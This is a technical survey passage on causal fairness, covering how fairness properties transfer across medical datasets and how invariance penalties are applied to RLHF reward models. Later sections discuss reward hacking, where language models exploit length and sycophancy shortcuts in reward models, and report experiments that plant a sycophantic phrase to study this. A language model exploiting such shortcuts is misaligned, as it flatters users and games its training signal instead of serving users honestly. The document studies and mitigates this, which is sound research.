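Both sets of theorems are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Anthis and Veitch assume a purely spurious association, so X₀ contains everything in the input that is useful once Z is known. In the admissions example, the college sees only race and a test score, and race affects the score. X₀ is therefore empty, and the association would be purely spurious only if scores did not help predict graduation among applicants of the same race. In the simulation they help substantially, because better-prepared students score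 higher.

Whether fairness reduces accuracy also depends on why the groups differ. Makar and D'Amour assume that Z does not cause Y, and Anthis and Veitch evaluate accuracy in a population without selection bias. In the simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues, unequal opportunities leave some applicants less prepared for college. Correcting how the data were collected would not remove this difference, and the college has to choose among applicants as they are.

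The theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues holds for "almost every distribution", but X-ray diagnosis may be an exception. The anti-causal graph makes X₀ independent of Z given Y, so any cut-off based on X₀ gives both groups the same error rates. Such an exact match is extremely unlikely in a distribution drawn at random, but an analyst may have good reason to expect it when a disease looks the same in men and women. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against equalized odds for X-rays, but a strong one against imposing a causal fairness rule on admissions without checking its consequences.

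They recommend choosing policies by their expected outcomes and stating any preference for diversity in the utility function. This still requires causal knowledge, such as how likely each applicant is to graduate if admitted, and agreement on which outcomes matter.

### Fairness that did not transfer

Even when the graph is right, a change in the data may go beyond the association between Y and Z. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, list conditions under which each property carries over to a new environment E:

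| Property | Carries over if |
|---|---|
| error rate for given inputs | Y ⊥ E given the inputs |
| gap in demographic parity | inputs ⊥ E given Z |
| gap in equalized odds | inputs ⊥ E given Y and Z |

The condition for equalized odds holds in the chest X-ray experiment by design, because the process that produces the image from Y and Z stays fixed. It failed in both medical applications that Schrouff and colleagues studied.

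In the first application, a network identified skin conditions from photographs and patient information. It was trained on 12,024 cases from two US states and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. A case counted as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three guesses. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05% on the US data and 12.86% on the Colombian data.

To find out why, they tested whether the environment directly affected each variable in the causal graph. For each variable, they reweighted the data so that its causes had the same distribution in both places, then checked whether its own distribution still differed. They found that the Colombian patients were older, that some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, and that the images differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, in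 one group of older women, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the US.

The other application predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained the model on 80% of their data from 17,641 patients in general units, then tested whether its fairness carried over to 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between the sexes grew from 1% to 2.7%. Patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units but at an advantage in the cardiac ones. The patients' age, sex, other illnesses and treatments all differed between the units, probably because the reason for admission, which was not in the model's inputs, influenced everything else.

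Correcting the model on the original data made it less fair in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups, which reduced the accuracy gap in the general units from 7% to 0.8%. In the cardiac units, however, the adjustment raised the violation of equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4%.

These failures violate the assumptions of Makar and D'Amour's theorem, so they do not contradict it, but they show that a developer cannot take those assumptions for granted. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model will be used. Their tests can miss a change when the sample is small, so passing them does not prove that fairness will transfer.

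### Evidence from 2026

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where only the base rates within groups change and P(X | Y, Z) stays the same. A fixed classifier that satisfies equalized odds still satisfies it exactly after the change, but the share of people it flags in a group depends on the group's base rate. If 30% of each group are sick, the sign rule flags 38% of both groups, and 63% of the people it flags are sick. If the base rate in one group then rises to 50%, the rule flags 50% of that group, and 80% of those flagged are sick. The rule now violates demographic parity and calibration by group, although the rule itself has not changed.

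Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the effects on the two groups happen to be equal. For organizations that must meet demographic parity, they propose estimating the new base rates from unlabelled data and choosing new cut-offs for each group. In the anti-causal setting, using different cut-offs for the two groups would generally violate equalized odds.

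Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested common methods for making classifiers fairer. They inferred several causal graphs that fit a dataset, generated similar datasets from these graphs and retrained the classifier on each. A method failed if their search found one dataset where it narrowed the gap in true-positive rates between groups and another where it widened it. Threshold Optimizer, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, passed in only 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm, and Calibrated Equalized Odds passed in 2. On census data, Threshold Optimizer reduced the gap by 10 points in one generated dataset and increased it by 27 in another.

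Monjezi and colleagues also simulated changes in the label rate to test simpler practices, such as selecting fewer inputs. Removing sex from the inputs of a census income model narrowed the gap by 26 points in one case and widened it by 24 in another. This is compatible with Asiaee and Aryan's result, which concerns a fixed classifier. The simulations show that success on one dataset is weak evidence for success on a similar one. The counts of failures don't measure how often these methods fail in practice, because the search looked for the worst cases in synthetic data and assumed no hidden common causes.

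Sampling error can also look like a failure of transfer. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports that fairness measures vary greatly from sample to sample on some datasets, including one on consumer credit. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 cases, trained a classifier on each sample and compared its unfairness on that sample with its unfairness on the full dataset. They also calculated the highest unfairness among all distributions close to the sample, which usually exceeded the unfairness on the full dataset. A hospital that checks a model on a few hundred of its own patients should therefore report a range for the fairness gap as well as an estimate.

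## Apply the method to language models and reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model of these choices,

P(annotator prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ converts their difference into a probability. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

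Here X is a prompt and an answer, Y is whether the annotator preferred that answer, and f is the reward model. Z might be the answer's length, whether it agrees with the user, or whether the prompt mentions the user's race. A counterfactually invariant reward model would give the same score if only Z changed.

A shortcut in a reward model does more damage than one in diagnosis, because the language model learns to exploit it. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how such a shortcut can arise. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length, but preferences depend only on content. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content. Because length carries information about content that the noisy measure misses, linear regression gives length a weight of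 about 0.53, and a language model could raise its score just by writing more.

This search for high scores can also produce answers unlike any in the training data. The theorems of Veitch and colleagues cover a change in the association between Y and Z, but not this kind of shift.

### Which penalty fits preference labels

Annotators read the answers before they choose, so a reward model predicts in the causal direction, from cause to effect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw this graph and add an arrow from Z to Y, because annotators may simply like long or flattering answers. As with the biased crime records, Y is a collider between Z and X₀, the part of the input that Z does not affect. An invariant reward model therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z, and the marginal penalty is the appropriate one.

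For some preference data, a developer decides which answer will be the good one and then has both written to match. Here the label comes before the text, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one.

Neither penalty is appropriate if quality and length share a cause, as in the simulation. Suppose half of all answers come from careful writers, whose answers are correct 80% of the time and long 80% of the time. Both figures are 20% for careless writers, and length has no effect on correctness for either group. A reward model that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest then averages 0.68 for long answers and 0.32 for short ones. It violates f(X) ⊥ Z although it ignores length. If annotators approve 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, the averages among approved answers still differ, at 0.95 for long answers and 0.81 for short ones. By the adjustment-set rule, the right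 condition is f(X) ⊥ Z given whether the writer is careful, but preference data rarely record this.

Both answers in a pair share any attribute of the prompt, such as the user's sex, so a constant bonus for one sex cancels in r₁ − r₂. The problem arises when the reward model favours different answers for different users, which the marginal penalty can miss. Suppose half of the answers to each sex are warm and half are technical. If a reward model gives 1 to warm answers for women and technical answers for men, and 0 to the rest, the scores have the same distribution for both sexes and the marginal penalty is zero. But a language model trained on these scores would learn to answer women warmly and men technically.

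### Penalties on the reward model

Wang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3 8B with a marginal MMD penalty, and with a conditional one that they applied separately to preferred and rejected answers. They then used each reward model to train a language model.

To create a sycophancy shortcut, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the other 20%. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts. This share was 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

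The causal graph probably explains the difference. The researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so the label (Y) causes the phrase (Z). A reward model that scores only the rest of the answer, giving 1 to preferred answers and 0 to rejected ones, averages 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it. The marginal penalty discourages this reward model, but the conditional one does not. The experiment is a weaker test of sycophancy. The user's suggestion in the prompts was always correct, so the experiment measures whether the model repeats a stock phrase, not whether it endorses a mistake.

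They divided answers into bins by length and penalized differences between every pair of bins. Both penalties produced language models with higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty. Stronger penalties also moved shorter answers up the ranking. This corrects a preference for long answers only up to a point, since an invariant reward model would not prefer short answers either.

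In a third experiment, every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and the reward model had to score the correct sentiment label above the incorrect one. In the table, bias is the average size of the bias score over three concepts, and accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept.

| Reviews | Ordinary: bias | Marginal: bias | Conditional: bias | Ordinary: accuracy | Marginal: accuracy | Conditional: accuracy |
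|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67% | 65% | 82% |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three datasets, but on IMDB it left the model only slightly better than guessing. Guessing at random would also show no bias, so the low bias score on IMDB is not a success. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between the two penalties to future work.

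### Measure what a reward model responds to

A developer who compares the average scores of long and short answers will confuse the effect of length with the effects of everything that accompanies it. Reber and colleagues designed their double-rewriting method for this problem. In one test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and sampled 9,374 film reviews so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. When they compared average scores, the estimated effect of length grew. When they compared each review with a single rewrite, the estimate started near zero but became steadily more negative. With two rewrites, it stayed near zero throughout.

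They then examined several leading reward models. Simple comparisons gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The developers of one model had tried to remove the length bias of another. Double rewriting suggested that they had reduced this bias less than it seemed, and that their model might now penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how people measured it.

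These are average effects, and they depend on the direction of the change, so lengthening short answers can have a different effect from shortening long ones. They also do not show how a language model trained on the reward will behave.

*DynaCF* (2026) describes a check on individual comparisons. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralize formatting, verbosity or tone, keeps the rejected answer fixed, and records

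change = |(r₊ − r₋) − (r₊′ − r₋)|

where r₊, r₋ and r₊′ are the scores of the preferred, rejected and rewritten answers. It also records whether the rewritten answer now loses. When no valid rewrite is available, the method sets the sensitivity to zero, which makes an untested example look like an invariant one.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score hardly varies with answer length. On preferred answers to mathematics questions, the averages for different length bins had a standard deviation of 0.03. The test covered only these averages, not individual scores.

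*SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy in the language model itself by reversing the user's stated opinion while keeping the factual content fixed. A positive score means the model agrees more with whichever side the user takes. The intervention is clean because the opinion in a prompt is easy to reverse without changing the question.

### Train on generated counterfactuals

A penalty needs a list of shortcuts, and a reward model may find ones that nobody has listed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the opposite end. Their method, Crome, asks a language model which qualities make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, and creates two kinds of training pair:

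- Causal pairs contain an answer and a version of it that is better or worse in one such quality. The reward model has to prefer the better version.
- Neutral pairs contain two answers matched with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model has to score them equally.

For a neutral pair, the loss is

−½[log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

which is lowest when r₁ = r₂. The neutral pairs matter because a clearer or more complete rewrite is often longer too, so causal pairs alone could teach the model to reward length.

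Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, where a reward model has to identify the better of two answers. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and direct comparison of answers, Crome raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Most of the gain came from safety (77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%). In another test, Crome and the ordinary reward model each selected the best of 32 answers, and GPT-4 compared their selections. Crome won 45% of these comparisons and lost 22%.

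A reward model can become more accurate without becoming more invariant. reWordBench tests invariance more directly by changing inputs in ways that preserve their meaning. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. The drops are similar, so Crome is more accurate on reworded inputs mostly because it is more accurate in general.

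The theory behind Crome also assumes that improving a quality never changes a spurious feature, although the paper gives an example where improving clarity changes length. The neutral pairs address this only indirectly. A reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are irrelevant and still reward it when they are relevant.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also presents a method that needs no list of shortcuts. The method predicts the prompt from the answer and uses how closely the prediction matches the real prompt as an extra training signal. This raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model. However, the signal rewards relevance, and a long or flattering answer can still be relevant.

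Generated variants can also serve as environments. Cheng et al. had GPT-4.5 rewrite reasoning problems as mathematical, medical, legal and scientific problems with the same logic, then suppressed the parameter updates on which the four versions disagreed. The large gains they report are not reliable enough to support the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on all four versions scores 65.1% on one benchmark, while an ablation that appears to be the same procedure scores 75.1%. Removing one component lowers the score by exactly 3.2 points on each of three benchmarks, and removing another lowers it by exactly 5.8 on each, although scores vary by about half a point between runs. The reported 71.6% on held-out subjects of the MATH benchmark is also implausibly high for LLaMA-2 7B. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, greatly expanded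 the mathematical training of the same model and reached 40.6% on MATH.

### Change the user's race or sex

DiscrimEval, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, tests a language model's yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The tester changes the person's age, race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name. Wang and colleagues used it on language models they had trained with and without penalties on 60 groups of demographic terms. The scores below measure the average effect of the three attributes, so lower is better.

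| Language model | Stated | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.334 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 |

Implied attributes affected every model far more than stated ones did, so a developer who tests only stated attributes could miss most of the effect. The penalties reduced these effects on average, but the conditional penalty raised the effect of implied gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

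Demir, Shen and colleagues studied open-ended answers in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026). They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person is black or white, or female or male. They classed 1,737 pairs as invariant (both prompts should get the same advice), 379 as dependent (correct answers have to differ) and 466 as agnostic (either approach is acceptable).

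They first gave a reward model identical answers under both prompts of each invariant pair. It scored the same answer 0.243 higher on average when the prompt said "white" instead of "black", and 0.236 higher for "male" instead of "female". A constant bonus would be harmless, because GRPO, the training method they used, compares only answers to the same prompt. But the bonus depended on which prompt the answer was written for. Switching the prompt from "black" to "white" raised the score by 0.331 for answers written for white users and by 0.153 for answers written for black users. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a reward for tailoring the answer to the user's race. The corresponding reward for sex is about 0.15.

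To see the effect on a language model, Demir and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text without references to people. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, its answers scored higher with the reward model, but its gap on DiscrimEval had grown and it did worse on all four of their measures of equal treatment. Their best alternative penalizes the squared gap

E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))]

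for each prompt in a pair. Here x is the prompt for one group, y is an answer to it, y′ is an answer to the other group's prompt, and τ swaps demographic words such as "she" and "he". Both terms use the same prompt, so any constant bonus cancels. This gave the most equal treatment in open-ended answers at a similar reward, but no method restored the invariance of the starting model. Equal average rewards also do not guarantee equal answers, because warm and technical advice may happen to score the same.

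The format of a test can change its result. Ordinary GRPO looked harmless on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Another method, which trained the model to predict the same next word under both prompts, did well on forced choices but poorly in open-ended answers. When asked how to save money, the model trained this way told a white user that race has no bearing on saving, but directed a Black user to Black-led financial institutions and churches.

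The scores for open-ended answers are uncertain. Three language models judged them, and each saw only one answer and had to imagine the other. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

A reward model gives a fixed score to a given prompt and answer, so if a demographic swap in the prompt changes the score of an identical answer, the model is not invariant to that wording. A language model's answers vary by chance, so the tester has to sample many answers to each prompt. Even then, an average gap of zero does not prove invariance, as with the speck predictor. The swap changes only how the prompt describes a person, while real users may reveal their background through dialect or the questions they ask. Swapping a name can change the suggested age or class as well as race.

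### When Z matters or cannot change alone

Length is the hardest case. Wang and colleagues point out that it is difficult to turn a 100-word answer into its 50-word counterfactual, since the shorter version has to leave something out. Every sentence adds to an answer's length, so a reward model that was strictly invariant to length would have almost nothing left to base a score on. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information, and that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (word fragments). Padding, meaning words that add no information, is a better choice of Z, because a developer can add or remove it without changing the substance and nobody has a reason to reward it.

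Race and sex matter for some requests but not for others, so a developer must decide prompt by prompt where to require invariance. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their classes rest on contestable value judgements. When they applied their penalty only to the invariant pairs in a mixed training set, judges rated the answers to dependent prompts about as highly as before training. But the model did worse than one trained with ordinary GRPO on questions that require different treatment, and its DiscrimEval gap ended just as large.

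Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing a single bias shifts optimization pressure elsewhere. It cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a language model trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also learned to exploit the other. A developer who penalizes length should therefore measure agreement with the user before and after adding the penalty, even if agreement was not the original concern.
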